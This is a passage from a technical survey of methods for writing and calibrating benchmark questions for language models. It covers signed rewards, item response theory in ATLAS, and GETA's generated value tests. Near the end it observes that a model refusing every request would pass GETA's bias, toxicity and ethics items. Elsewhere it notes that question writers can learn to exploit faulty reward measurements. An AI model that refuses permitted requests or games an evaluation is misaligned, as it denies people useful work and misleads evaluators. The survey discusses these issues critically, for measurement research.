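With one answer per solver, luck in the signed reward still averages out over many questions. A single reward is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 when both solvers pass half the time. Ten answers from each solver would reduce that to about 0.2, but collecting them for the final question of an Ask-E training session would raise the number of solver answers from 8 to 26. With a fixed budget, a developer may learn more by training on more questions with one answer per solver and saving repeated attempts for questions that might go into a test.

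Selvendran and Zhang paid a similar price for their disagreement reward, which roughly tripled the total GPU time compared with a single solver.

A drawback of a signed reward is that someone has to name the stronger model. If the ranking is wrong, the writer learns to produce questions that only the weaker model can solve. Even when the overall ranking is correct, the reward penalises questions that reveal a real strength of the weaker model, such as the small Gemma model's safer responses to harmful requests. A developer could avoid some of these problems by ranking the models separately for each subject, or by training only on pairs whose order is clear.

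Signed rewards were in use before language models were trained to write questions. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues trained a program to design mazes for a learning agent. Because a designer rewarded only for the agent's failures can make the goal unreachable, they added a second agent and rewarded the designer for the second agent's score minus the first's. The designer therefore got no reward for an impossible maze.

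To reduce noise, both agents tried each maze several times, and the designer's reward was the second agent's best result minus the first agent's average. Taking the best result is a sensible way to find out whether a maze can be solved, but it would make this a poor reward for test questions. If two equally able solvers each had four attempts and passed half the time, the average reward would be 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44 rather than zero. Using the average for both solvers removes this bias.

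*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) requires the stronger of two models to score higher over repeated attempts. Its system writes questions about computer science papers, each with a list of scoring criteria. A weak solver, Qwen3.5-4B, and a strong one with 397 billion parameters each answer three times. The system accepts a question only if the strong solver averages at least 0.65, the weak one averages below 0.5, and the gap is at least 0.20. If it rejects the question, it uses the results to write another.

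| Questions on computer science papers | Weak solver | Strong solver | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in one attempt | 0.677 | 0.696 | 0.019 |
| Accepted after repeated attempts | 0.458 | 0.772 | 0.314 |

Some of the gap in the second row could be luck, because the system selected questions using these same scores. But when Kulikov and colleagues tested the weak solver again on 100 accepted questions, it averaged only 0.366, so its low scores were not just bad luck. The method needed many rounds, averaging 6.6 per accepted question. More than 10,000 papers produced 2,800 accepted questions, and a final quality check removed over half of them.

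On the original legal questions, the one-attempt gap between the two models was already 0.56. The system deliberately reduced it to 0.42 because the weak solver had scored zero so often that it could learn little from those questions. The new questions were better for training but worse at separating the two models, so a developer should not use the same reward for training and testing.

A signed reward also gives the writer an incentive to set scoring criteria that favour the stronger model. Kulikov and colleagues used an automated search to improve their system's instructions, which raised the share of successful questions from 62.1% to 79.6%. One change removed criteria that deducted points, because these had often lowered the strong solver's score. Those criteria may have been unfair, but the same search could just as easily remove fair ones that the strong solver failed. The rewarded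 writer should not control the answer key or the scoring criteria.

### Whether a split carries over to other models

Even when the stronger model reliably solves a question and the weaker one reliably fails it, the result is evidence about only those two models. A steep item separates only models whose ability is near its difficulty, so a question that splits two weak models may be useless for comparing two strong ones.

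A question that targets a weakness specific to one model may not separate other models, even those at the same level. Another small model might count the "AB" strings correctly, and a model much stronger than Ministral might make the same mistake.

The Ask-E benchmark does not show how common this is, because only two of the 20 solvers answer each final question. Having the other 18 answer one writer's 1,900 final questions would take about 34,000 more answers. Correlating the solvers' success on each question with their scores on an established test would then show which splits reflect a wider difference.

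Henniger and Poesia provide some encouraging evidence. In their duels, a writer scores only if its own solution works and its opponent fails, and a program checks both. When they later gave the puzzles to three outside models, writers that often defeated their opponents also tended to defeat the outside models, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98. These correlations are across 18 writers, not individual puzzles, and they concern difficulty. A writer whose puzzles are hard for all solvers would do well on this check even if the puzzles did not rank solvers correctly.

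In MathDuels, each model attempts every problem it didn't write, so the results show directly whether a problem separates the whole field. About 39% of the 559 valid problems were solved by every model that attempted them, even though the writers were told to make them hard.

Rubinstein and colleagues' proof for choosing the items on which models disagree most assumes that the model being scored is drawn at random from that same set of models. The proof therefore supports using a larger and more varied set, but it does not guarantee that the items will separate a new model.

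Fitting questions to one pair of models is an advantage for some kinds of training. In *Ask to Distill*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained question writers for distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions one piece of text at a time. They trained a separate writer for each student-teacher pair because a question's usefulness depends on both models.

At each point in the student's answer, the reward combined how much the teacher's predictions differed from the student's with how much probability the teacher gave to the student's most likely continuations, because the later training adjusts only those. In all seven comparisons, across mathematics, programming and customer-service tasks, students trained on these questions did better on average than students trained on the real questions with the most disagreement. Disagreement between a teacher and a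 student was therefore not enough to identify the best training questions, even for that teacher and student.

A test has to separate models that did not exist when its questions were written. A developer can check for this by keeping several solvers out of training, including some from other model families, and measuring whether new questions separate them in the expected order. If the split rate rises for the training pairs but not for the held-out solvers, the question writer is learning the quirks of the solvers used in training.

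## ATLAS and calibrated question banks: rewarding statistical information

An Ask-E session compares only two models. A calibrated question bank puts all its items, and all the models that have answered them, on one scale of difficulty and ability. A developer can then calculate how much any item would help to measure a model at a given level. Adaptive tests use this calculation to choose their questions, and developers could also use it to reward question writers for the Fisher information that a new item adds to the bank. This reward only works if the developer can estimate an item's discrimination accurately, which is harder than estimating its difficulty.

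### How ATLAS calibrates its banks

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) built ATLAS, an adaptive testing system, from five public benchmarks. They took models' answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. For HellaSwag, they calibrated the items on 3,467 models and tested the system on 386 others.

They first removed items that more than 95% of the models passed and items with a point-biserial correlation below 0.1. They then fitted the three-parameter model, which adds a guessing parameter c to the two-parameter one:

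P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With this model, a very weak test taker's chance of passing an item approaches c instead of zero. Fitting thousands of items at once takes too long, so Li and colleagues split each benchmark into groups of at least 100 items and fitted each group separately. This gave each group its own scale. Since every model had answered every item, the researchers could align the scales by adjusting them until the average and spread of the models' abilities matched in all groups.

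### How the test chooses the next item

ATLAS sets a new model's initial ability estimate to 0 and gives the model the item whose difficulty is closest to 0. After each answer, it updates the estimate and calculates every unused item's information at that estimate. It then picks one of the five most informative items at random. The test stops when the standard error of the estimate falls below a set limit. Every test has between 30 and 500 items.

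The results below use a limit of 0.1. The error is the average absolute difference between the estimated ability and the estimate from the full bank.

| Benchmark | Items in bank | Items used by ATLAS | Error, ATLAS | Error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,046 | 78 | 0.149 | 0.176 |
| TruthfulQA | 628 | 51 | 0.067 | 0.105 |
| HellaSwag | 5,608 | 39 | 0.154 | 0.231 |
| GSM8K | 1,307 | 73 | 0.159 | 0.164 |
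| ARC | 842 | 77 | 0.099 | 0.147 |

ATLAS used between 91% and 99% fewer items than the full banks. A revised version of the paper gives 41 items for HellaSwag, still under 1% of the bank. The advantage over a random sample is smaller, particularly on GSM8K. In the revised version, Li and colleagues also used the ability estimates to predict each model's ordinary accuracy on all of GSM8K. Predictions from 70 adaptive items were off by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for 100 random items.

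The standard errors also look too small. If a standard error of 0.1 were accurate, the average absolute error would be about 0.08, but on HellaSwag it was almost twice that. One possible reason is that the items measure several abilities, so a small selection can measure a different mix of them than the full bank does. Another is that Li and colleagues used different statistical methods for the adaptive and full-bank estimates.

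Another possible reason is the information formula. The 2025 version of the paper gives a²P(1 − P), which is correct for the two-parameter model. With guessing, the correct formula is

I = a²(P − c)²(1 − P) / ((1 − c)²P)

The table compares the two formulas for a four-option item with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25.

| Ability θ | Chance of passing | Information, formula in the paper | Information, correct formula |
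|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

At an ability of −3, the model is guessing, so its answer provides almost no information about its ability. The simpler formula still gives the item a high value. If the ATLAS software uses that formula too, it will overstate the precision of its tests. Used as a reward, the formula would encourage a question writer to produce multiple-choice items far too hard for the models it needs to measure.

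### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues used the two-parameter model and always gave the most informative item. They tested the method on versions of six language models saved at different points in training. The table compares it with fixed sets of items that earlier methods selected. Rank distance is the gap between a model's predicted and actual rank on a related benchmark. Fluctuation is how much the score changes from one saved version to the next, relative to the overall change during training. Lower is better for both.

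| Items per benchmark | Rank distance, fixed set | Rank distance, adaptive | Fluctuation, fixed set | Fluctuation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |

With 100 items, the adaptive test predicted ranks only slightly better than the fixed set, but its scores fluctuated far less. Hofmann and colleagues found that using ability estimates instead of accuracy improved the predictions, and choosing items adaptively reduced the fluctuations. On MMLU, their method did better on both measures than a random sample with fifty times as many items.

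These results are good evidence that item information helps choose among existing questions. Using it to reward a question writer is a harder test, because the writer will keep producing questions that the formula scores too highly.

### Information as a reward

An information reward should depend on which models the developer wants to compare and on what the bank can already measure. Suppose an adaptive test has a fixed length. A new item is useful for a model only if it provides more information than the least informative item the test would otherwise give that model. A suitable reward is therefore

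reward = average over the target models of max(0, I_new(θ) − I_bank(θ))

Here I_new(θ) is the new item's information for a model of ability θ, and I_bank(θ) is the information from the item it would replace.

Suppose the developer wants to compare models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3, but the bank contains only items with a = 2 and b = 0. The rewards for five new items would be as follows.

| New item | Information at θ = 1 | At θ = 2 | At θ = 3 | Reward |
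|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the bank: a = 2, b = 0 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Steeper but easier: a = 3, b = −1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Harder but shallow: a = 0.5, b = 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Harder and fairly steep: a = 1.5, b = 2 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Harder and reversed: a = −1.5, b = 2 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The reward is correctly zero for the steepest item, which is too easy for these models. It favours the fourth item, which measures a range the bank covers poorly. The reversed item receives the same reward, so its direction needs a separate check.

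ATLAS would not solve this problem automatically. Li and colleagues suggest that IRT reduces the influence of reversed items, citing a WinoGrande item with a = −0.43. That item has a low weight because the magnitude of a is small, not because a is negative.

The formula also assumes that answers to different items are independent once ability is known. Near-copies of one question break this assumption, because a model that solves one will probably solve the others. Ten rewordings of a good item could each earn the full reward while adding little information beyond the original. A similarity penalty that also compares the required reasoning would help.

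### How much of the estimated discrimination is luck

The error in a correlation is easiest to calculate on Fisher's scale, which converts a correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models on the panel. This formula is only approximate for right-or-wrong items, but it shows how quickly the role of luck grows when a developer picks the best of many candidates.

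Among 100 items with no real discrimination, the best will be about 2.5 standard errors above zero on average. With ten models, the standard error is 0.38, so the best item has a z of about 0.95, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.74. The table extends the calculation to larger panels of up to 192 models, the number that answered the safety questions analysed in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*.

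| Models on the panel | Standard error of z | Expected best of 100 worthless items | Expected best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 60 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 192 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.74 would look excellent in any of the exam studies, but with ten models and 100 candidate questions it could easily arise by chance. With 192 models, it would be strong evidence that the question does separate models.

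Truong and colleagues point out that many language models share training data and designs, so a panel of them provides less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated test takers would. They recommend a panel of 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

The information formula makes the problem worse because it squares the estimate of a. If the estimate has a standard error of s, its square is too high by s² on average. An item with a true a of 0 and a standard error of 0.5 will therefore look, on average, as informative as an item whose true a is 0.5. Estimating a on two separate panels and multiplying the results would remove this bias if the errors are independent. The developer would still need to check the signs, since two negative estimates have a positive product.

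### Confirming the reward on a fresh panel

Selecting the items that score best makes their estimates too high, so the developer has to measure them again on a second panel of models not used in the selection. A worthless item that scored 0.74 on the first panel will score about zero on average on the second.

This can require fairly few answers. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 items on 20 models, keeps the best 100 and gives those to another 172 models. The two stages take 37,200 answers, compared with 192,000 for giving every item to all 192 models. If most of the candidates are worthless, the first stage will still keep about five out of six items with a true correlation of 0.5. Only the second panel's answers should count towards the final estimate.

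In reinforcement learning, some of the chance error in the rewards averages out over thousands of questions, but the peculiarities of a fixed panel do not. For example, if the panel's strongest models come from one company, questions that depend on that company's formatting habits will seem to discriminate well, and the writer can learn to produce them. Changing the panel during training reduces this risk. Testing the questions on held-out model families can reveal the problem, but only until the developer starts using those families to choose which version of the writer to keep.

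### Problems with fitting the models

A larger panel does not help if the software cannot fit the data reliably. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* by simulating response matrices with known abilities and item properties. They based the simulations on six widely used benchmarks, covered 18,000 conditions and compared four estimation methods.

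The older methods were too slow or demanding for some large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when the panel was small or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Both conditions are common in AI evaluation, where a panel may contain clusters of strong and weak models.

One of the four methods used PSN-IRT, the kind of neural network that Zhou and colleagues developed for their study of 11 benchmarks. Their panel had only 12 models, so the network estimates each item's properties from 12 right-or-wrong results and whatever it can learn from other items. A question writer's reward would use these values for single items, which are probably less reliable than the benchmark averages.

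A simpler model avoids some of this error. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) compared models with one, two and three parameters per item, using results from 172 test takers on 217,268 questions. It chose the one-parameter model because the extra parameters increased the risk of fitting noise. That model gives every item the same discrimination, which is reasonable for estimating ability but useless for rewarding discrimination. Information then depends only on how close an item's difficulty is to the test taker's ability, so the reward would have the same weakness as R-Zero's.

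### Discrimination changes with the panel and the language

Even a precise estimate of an item's discrimination is specific to the group of test takers whose answers it is based on. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that IRT's estimates depend on the population and that IRT cannot predict results on items that lack calibration data. A new item therefore needs its own response data, and older items need new data as the models change.

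In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether an item keeps its properties when translated. They gave about 100 models a mathematics benchmark in 11 languages and a version of MMLU in seven, then fitted an item response model to each language separately. The rank correlation between languages averaged about 0.5 for difficulty but only about 0.10 for discrimination.

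Estimation error alone does not seem to explain the low figure, because the estimates within a language agreed strongly when Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and fitted each half separately. Discrimination may therefore depend on how well each model handles the language as well as on the problem itself. The models were also fairly similar, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and a more varied panel might show better agreement.

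Dhar and colleagues then kept the half of the items with the most information at average ability and compared the model ranking from those items with the ranking from all items. The figures below are median rank correlations for models they did not use to fit the item properties.

| Properties used to choose items | Mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter model, difficulty only | 0.970 | 0.932 |
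| Two-parameter model, difficulty and discrimination | 0.953 | 0.831 |
| Three-parameter model, difficulty only | 0.972 | 0.889 |
| Three-parameter model, difficulty and discrimination | 0.950 | 0.778 |
| Three-parameter model, all three properties | 0.951 | 0.691 |

Using discrimination made the agreement worse, especially on MMLU. The chosen items may have measured ability just as well, because the comparison ranking used plain accuracy, which gives good and bad items equal weight. The MMLU tests also had only about 33 items left after selection. Still, the result conflicts with the idea that adding estimated discrimination always improves a test.

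### Models with the same ability can have different strengths

The two-parameter model assumes that a language model with higher ability has a better chance on every item with positive discrimination. Luo and colleagues found clear exceptions. Two models with 70 billion parameters, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761. OpenBuddy was better at questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug was better at logical deductions about three objects.

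Some differences between models depended more on the position of the correct option than on the skill being tested. Two versions of Mistral 7B differed by four correct answers on a 250-item task about humorous changes to names. One was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C.

To describe such patterns, Luo and colleagues placed models and items on a map and added the distance between them to the one-parameter model:

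log-odds of passing = model's overall level + item's easiness − distance

A model does better than its overall level suggests on items near it on the map and worse on distant ones. No single discrimination value can describe an item on this map, because which of two models it favours depends on where the models are.

This matters more for an adaptive test than for a full benchmark. If 25 of 40 selected items have A as the correct option, a model that favours A will get too high an ability estimate. A long test with balanced options would limit the effect. Li and colleagues recommend balancing the mix of skills as the test selects items. A developer could similarly set quotas for question writers, for both topics and the positions of correct answers.

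### Finding wrong answer keys

Negative discrimination is more reliable as a warning than positive discrimination is as a reward, because people can check the flagged items. Li and colleagues found negative values for 3.2% to 5.7% of the items in their benchmarks and attributed them to annotation errors. But their WinoGrande example had a pass rate of 89%, which would be surprising if its answer key were wrong. They thought clues in its wording might have helped weaker models.

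Truong and colleagues had experts review the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. They found wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions, and scoring faults. For one GSM8K item with an answer of seven dollars, the scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". One safety item was a request for a character based on a negative stereotype, with "bird" used as slang for a woman. Models that took the word literally wrote about birds and got better safety scores than models that understood the request.

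Such faults can change rankings substantially. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before an earlier team removed faulty items, and second afterwards. The corrections to HLE changed its ranking much less.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, developed a test aimed specifically at wrong keys. They used 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, and left out models whose answers were too similar to those of others. Their model adds an upper limit, d, to the chance of passing:

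P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For each item, they fitted one curve that rises from c to 1 as ability increases (d = 1) and another that falls from c to 0 (d = 0). If the falling curve fits better, stronger models are more likely to reject the keyed answer, which suggests that the key is wrong.

| Items ranked by | Share of the top 200 with wrong keys |
|---|---|
| Better fit of the falling curve | 95.0% |
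| Disagreement of the ten best models with the key | 91.5% |
| Low correlation with the rest of the test | 88.0% |
| Low discrimination in the two-parameter model | 72.5% |

Low discrimination did worst because it also flags valid but uninformative items. The simple correlation did well enough for a first check. Land and Bikel judged the answer keys by using GPT-5.4 to combine the judgments of several strong models, so these percentages depend partly on strong models being right when they disagree with a key. Experts would be a more independent standard, especially on questions where strong models make the same mistake.

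Land and Bikel also found that one reward model, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the suspected wrong keys, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmark's answers in training. The developer of a question writer would not want such a model on the panel, because a strong model that has memorised wrong keys makes faulty items look sound.

Small panels also give many false alarms. With ten models, an item whose true correlation is 0.3 will appear reversed about one time in five. Items that measure a different but worthwhile skill can appear reversed too. A developer should therefore withhold the reward for a flagged item until someone has checked it, rather than penalise the writer immediately.

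### The attenuation paradox

Even if every estimate were exact, the most discriminating items would not always make the best test. The psychologist Jane Loevinger described this problem as the attenuation paradox in 1954. Making items agree more closely with each other can eventually make the total score a worse measure of ability.

Suppose a test has 20 items, all with difficulty 0, and the test takers' abilities follow a normal distribution. We can calculate the correlation between ability and the number of correct answers for different values of a.

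| Discrimination a of every item | Correlation between score and ability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| Vertical line | 0.80 |

Better discrimination helps at first because it reduces the role of luck. But as the curves get steeper, almost everyone above 0 passes all the items and almost everyone below 0 fails them all. In the extreme case, where the curves are vertical, 20 items provide no more information than one. If the difficulties of these items were instead spread evenly across the test takers, the correlation would be about 0.97.

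Subtracting what the bank already supplies reduces this problem by rewarding items at other difficulties, but it does not stop the content from narrowing in a similar way. The easiest way to make items agree with each other is to test the same small skill repeatedly. A bank full of questions about counting strings that do not contain "AB", for example, could have excellent statistics and still be a poor test of mathematics.

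### Exposure control

Adaptive tests tend to select items with high discrimination, so they use some items far too often and leave others unused. In schools, students may then share the most common questions. With language models, the questions may end up in training data. Exposure control limits how often a test uses each item.

Li and colleagues chose randomly among the five most informative items for this reason. They report that the average item appeared in fewer than 4% of the HellaSwag tests and conclude that models could hardly memorise the test. But the average is a poor measure of this risk, because over the whole bank it is the same however unevenly ATLAS uses the items. With 39 items per test and 5,608 in the bank, it must be 0.7%. The reported 3.9% makes sense if it covers only items that ATLAS used at least once, which would mean that more than four fifths of the bank went unused.

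The overlap between tests is more informative. On average, two models shared 15.8% of their HellaSwag items, more than twenty times the overlap expected from random selection. On the other benchmarks, the overlap reached 27%, above the 10% to 15% that Li and colleagues give as the usual limit for a good adaptive test. Every model also gets the same first item, because ATLAS always starts at an ability of 0 and chooses at random only from the second item.

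A stricter method limits the share of tests in which each item can appear and uses the next best item once an item reaches its limit. This makes each test slightly less precise but keeps the bank useful for longer. If the developer excludes overused items when calculating how much information the bank already supplies, a question writer can earn a reward for replacing them, even if the new items are no more informative than the old ones were.

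## GETA: an adaptive test that writes its own questions about values

ATLAS can choose only from questions already in its bank. If they are all too easy for a model, or were in its training data, the test cannot measure it well. *Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with GETA, an adaptive test in which a language model writes new items during the test. GETA covers social bias, ethics and toxicity, and a model passes an item by giving an acceptable answer.

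GETA uses the two-parameter model, but θ now stands for value conformity, meaning how reliably a model's answers respect the value being tested. An item is difficult if many models give unacceptable answers to it, even if a person would find it easy.

### How a test runs

Jiang and colleagues collected eight models' answers to 5,000 existing items for each value. With these they trained two small networks, one to estimate an item's properties and one to estimate a model's conformity. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as an item generator, which receives a difficulty and a discrimination and writes an item to match. Each model then takes a test with these steps:

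1. The model answers 50 existing items of medium difficulty, and GETA estimates its conformity.
2. GETA sets the target difficulty equal to that estimate, because an item gives the most information there, and asks for a fairly high discrimination.
3. The generator writes 100 new items near the target.
4. All eight models answer each new item four times, and GETA estimates the item's actual properties from the results.
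5. The ten items closest to the target count towards the model's score. Items that miss it by a wide margin become training data, labelled with their measured properties, and GETA retrains the generator once it has enough of them.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat ten times, so each model's score depends on about 150 items. GETA writes new items at every step, even when the bank already holds a suitable one.

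GETA needs more answers than giving every model all 5,000 existing items, so its advantage has to come from the new questions. Ten steps of 100 new items for each of eight models make 8,000 items, and four answers to each item from every model make 256,000 answers. Giving the existing items to the same models four times would take 160,000.

### The joint objective

GETA trains the two estimators and the generator together. Let x be an item's text, y the models' passes and fails, and d the item's difficulty and discrimination. Training maximises the right-hand side of

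log p(x, y) ≥ E[log p(y | θ, d)] + E[log p(x | d)] − KL[q(d | y) ‖ p(d)] − E[KL[q(θ | y, d) ‖ p(θ)]]

Here q stands for the networks' current estimates, and E is an average over them. The first term is high when the estimated conformity and item properties predict the passes and fails well. The second is high when the generator assigns high probability to the item's actual text given its properties. KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the last two terms keep the estimates close to a standard normal distribution unless the answers are evidence for different estimates. This helps when there are few answers per item.

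During the test, GETA also needs to learn from items outside the range of the original data. It then minimises

loss = L_fit + β × L_write − β × H

L_fit is the negative of the first, third and fourth terms above, and L_write is the negative of the second. H, the entropy of the generated text, rewards variety. Jiang and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the generator's errors count for much less than the estimators'.

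The generator learns by imitation which texts went with which properties, and it gets no reward for difficult or discriminating items. Its training therefore does less to encourage exploiting a faulty measurement than reinforcement learning would. The generator will still reproduce the fault, because the faulty measurements are its training labels.

### Writing to a target difficulty

Imitation worked well for controlling difficulty. Jiang and colleagues had several generators write bias questions at 25 levels of difficulty, 20 per level, and measured how often two models failed them.

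| Generator | Correlation with GPT-3.5-Turbo's failures | Correlation with Gemini 1.0 Pro's failures |
|---|---|---|
| GETA | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning | 0.11 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.44 | −0.12 |

The other three generators saw ten examples each and had almost no useful control over difficulty, much like GPT-4o when Muszyński and colleagues asked it for harder school questions. But both models that answered the questions were among the eight whose results had trained GETA's generator. The experiment shows that the generator learned what makes those models fail, but a newer model might fail on different questions.

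GETA controls discrimination less well. The network that estimates an item's properties takes a list of passes and fails without position codes, which would identify the model behind each result. Unless its last layer restores that information, the network can count passes but cannot distinguish passes by stronger models from passes by weaker ones, so it would estimate the same discrimination for a good item and a reversed one with equal pass rates.

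The published examples fit this explanation. Six bias items have these values:

| Difficulty | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 1.35 | 1.80 | 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3.26 | 3.32 | 3.42 | 3.19 | 3.52 | 3.64 |

Apart from the fourth item, discrimination rises smoothly with difficulty, as if one number determined both. The relationship is even closer to a straight line for three published items about virtue. A test can still rank models using difficulty alone, as one-parameter statistical models do, but a developer should not use these discrimination values to reward a question writer.

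### Comparison with older tests

The eight models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their rankings are now mainly useful for comparing the tests. On bias, Llama-2-7B ranked last on the existing items and first on GETA. On toxicity, it rose from seventh to first. On ethics, it ranked last on both tests, so its conformity to one value did not carry over to another.

In one generated bias item, models were asked whether "nurse" or "surgeon" better fitted a blank in a sentence about someone's mother. Llama-2-70B failed by choosing "nurse", while Llama-2-7B passed because it declined to choose. On GETA's bias items, 81% of the larger model's answers counted as biased, compared with 40% of the smaller one's. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the larger model follows instructions more readily, including the prompt's instruction to pick an option.

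To find out which test was more trustworthy, the GETA paper compared each test's results with two public leaderboards for safety and with newer datasets in other formats. The table converts the paper's figures to ordinary correlations. "Fixed bank" is an adaptive test that selects from the existing items.

| Value | Compared with | All existing items | Fixed bank | GETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Leaderboards | −0.40 | −0.18 | 0.89 |
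| Bias | Newer datasets | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Ethics | Leaderboards | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Ethics | Newer datasets | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Toxicity | Leaderboards | −0.48 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Toxicity | Newer datasets | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

GETA did much better on bias, but the existing items agreed best with both references on ethics. GETA's 90% intervals for the leaderboard figures are very wide, running from 0.26 to 0.99 for bias and from −0.46 to 0.95 for toxicity, which implies that only five models were compared. A third check used new questions from GETA's own generator and similar scoring, so it tested consistency more than validity.

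GETA's improvement depends more on its estimators than on its generator. When Jiang and colleagues kept the estimators but used a fixed question bank, average agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.82 for bias but rose from 0.89 to 0.91 for ethics and from 0.82 to 0.85 for toxicity. These averages have their own scale, where 0.5 means no correlation. Replacing the estimators with the usual statistical method lowered the average across all three values from 0.88 to 0.49, while freezing the generator during the test barely changed it.

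Five people with experience in AI safety also compared the models' answers in pairs. Their rankings correlated with GETA's at 0.83 for bias, 0.93 for commonsense ethics and 0.95 for toxicity. The correlations for the fixed bank were 0.74, 0.92 and 0.96, so again GETA had a clear advantage only on bias. For the full set of existing items, Jiang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 on commonsense ethics. The minus sign is probably a mistake, because those scores correlate with GETA's at about 0.83, and two sets of scores that similar cannot have strong correlations of opposite sign with the human rankings. It may come from using failure rates, for which a higher number is worse.

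Another adaptive test in the study, NCAT, ranked models backwards on questions about justice. Its scores correlated at −0.99 with the leaderboard and at about −0.9 with GETA's new questions. A flipped scale seems a more likely cause than the lack of training data that Jiang and colleagues blame, because noise usually pushes a correlation towards zero. In item response theory, reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination leaves every predicted pass rate unchanged. A developer therefore can't tell from the answers alone which end of the scale is the good one, and has to fix it with models or items whose position is already known.

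### Automatic judges of values

A generated question about values has no answer key, so GETA uses other models to decide which answers are acceptable. For bias, every question offers two options, and choosing either one counts as a failure. GPT-3.5-Turbo checks whether the answer makes a choice. It was right in all 100 cases Jiang and colleagues checked, but that only confirms that it can recognise a choice. One garbled item offered two strings of pronouns and adjectives to fill several blanks. Mistral Medium failed for picking the string it considered grammatical, which is weak evidence of social bias.

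For ethics, three trained classifiers judge the models' answers. They agreed with human labels on 89% to 94% of ordinary test questions. On a harder set, agreement was 88% for virtue, 80% for justice and 66% for commonsense. If GETA's commonsense questions are as hard to judge as that set, a model that always agreed with people would still be marked wrong on about a third of them. GETA gives harder items to models with higher scores, so the best models will probably get the most items that the classifiers misjudge, for the same reason that HLE's screen collected wrong answer keys.

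One of the hardest justice questions asked whether someone is justified in expecting to be fired for stealing $500. All eight models objected that stealing is wrong and so cannot be a reasonable excuse, and 63 of their 80 answers counted as incorrect. These errors seem to come from misreading the question rather than from poor moral judgment.

For toxicity, a moderation model scores each answer without its question. Jiang and colleagues left the question out because a harmful question can make a harmless answer look toxic. But without it, the model can miss a short answer that is harmful only in context, such as agreement with a dangerous plan.

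GETA also gives full marks for refusing, so a model that declined every request would pass all the questions on bias, toxicity, commonsense and justice. A generator trained on these results can learn that forced choices and confusing wording produce failures, because models that try to be helpful answer such questions. Adding harmless questions that a model should answer, and having people check a sample of the hardest items, would help separate good judgement from a habit of refusing.

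Researchers still use automatic judges for newer models. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), GPT-4o both wrote the questions and judged the answers of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.87 with how the models described their own values in a questionnaire. Both the scores and the descriptions come from models, which could all differ from people in the same way.

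### Value Compass

The website Value Compass uses GETA's approach to compare 33 models. Its 27 dimensions come from two theories of human values, a set of values proposed for language models and a list of safety risks (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Value Compass Benchmarks*). The platform can generate new questions whenever a developer releases or updates a model.

Yao and colleagues kept the idea of an evolving generator but changed its objective:

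objective = (1 − α) × divergence + α × value elicitation

Divergence measures how much the models differ in the values they express. Value elicitation measures how strongly a question brings out values, which excludes neutral questions such as those about science. The weight α sets the balance between the two. GETA aims for a difficulty near one model's conformity, whereas this objective favors questions that make models disagree.

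To identify the values in an answer, the platform uses *CLAVE*, which combines a large model with a smaller, fine-tuned one. The large model recognises general ideas in varied wording, and the smaller one matches them to a particular set of values. CLAVE uses both because, as automatic judges, large models are known to favour common values and small ones to handle unfamiliar phrasing poorly.

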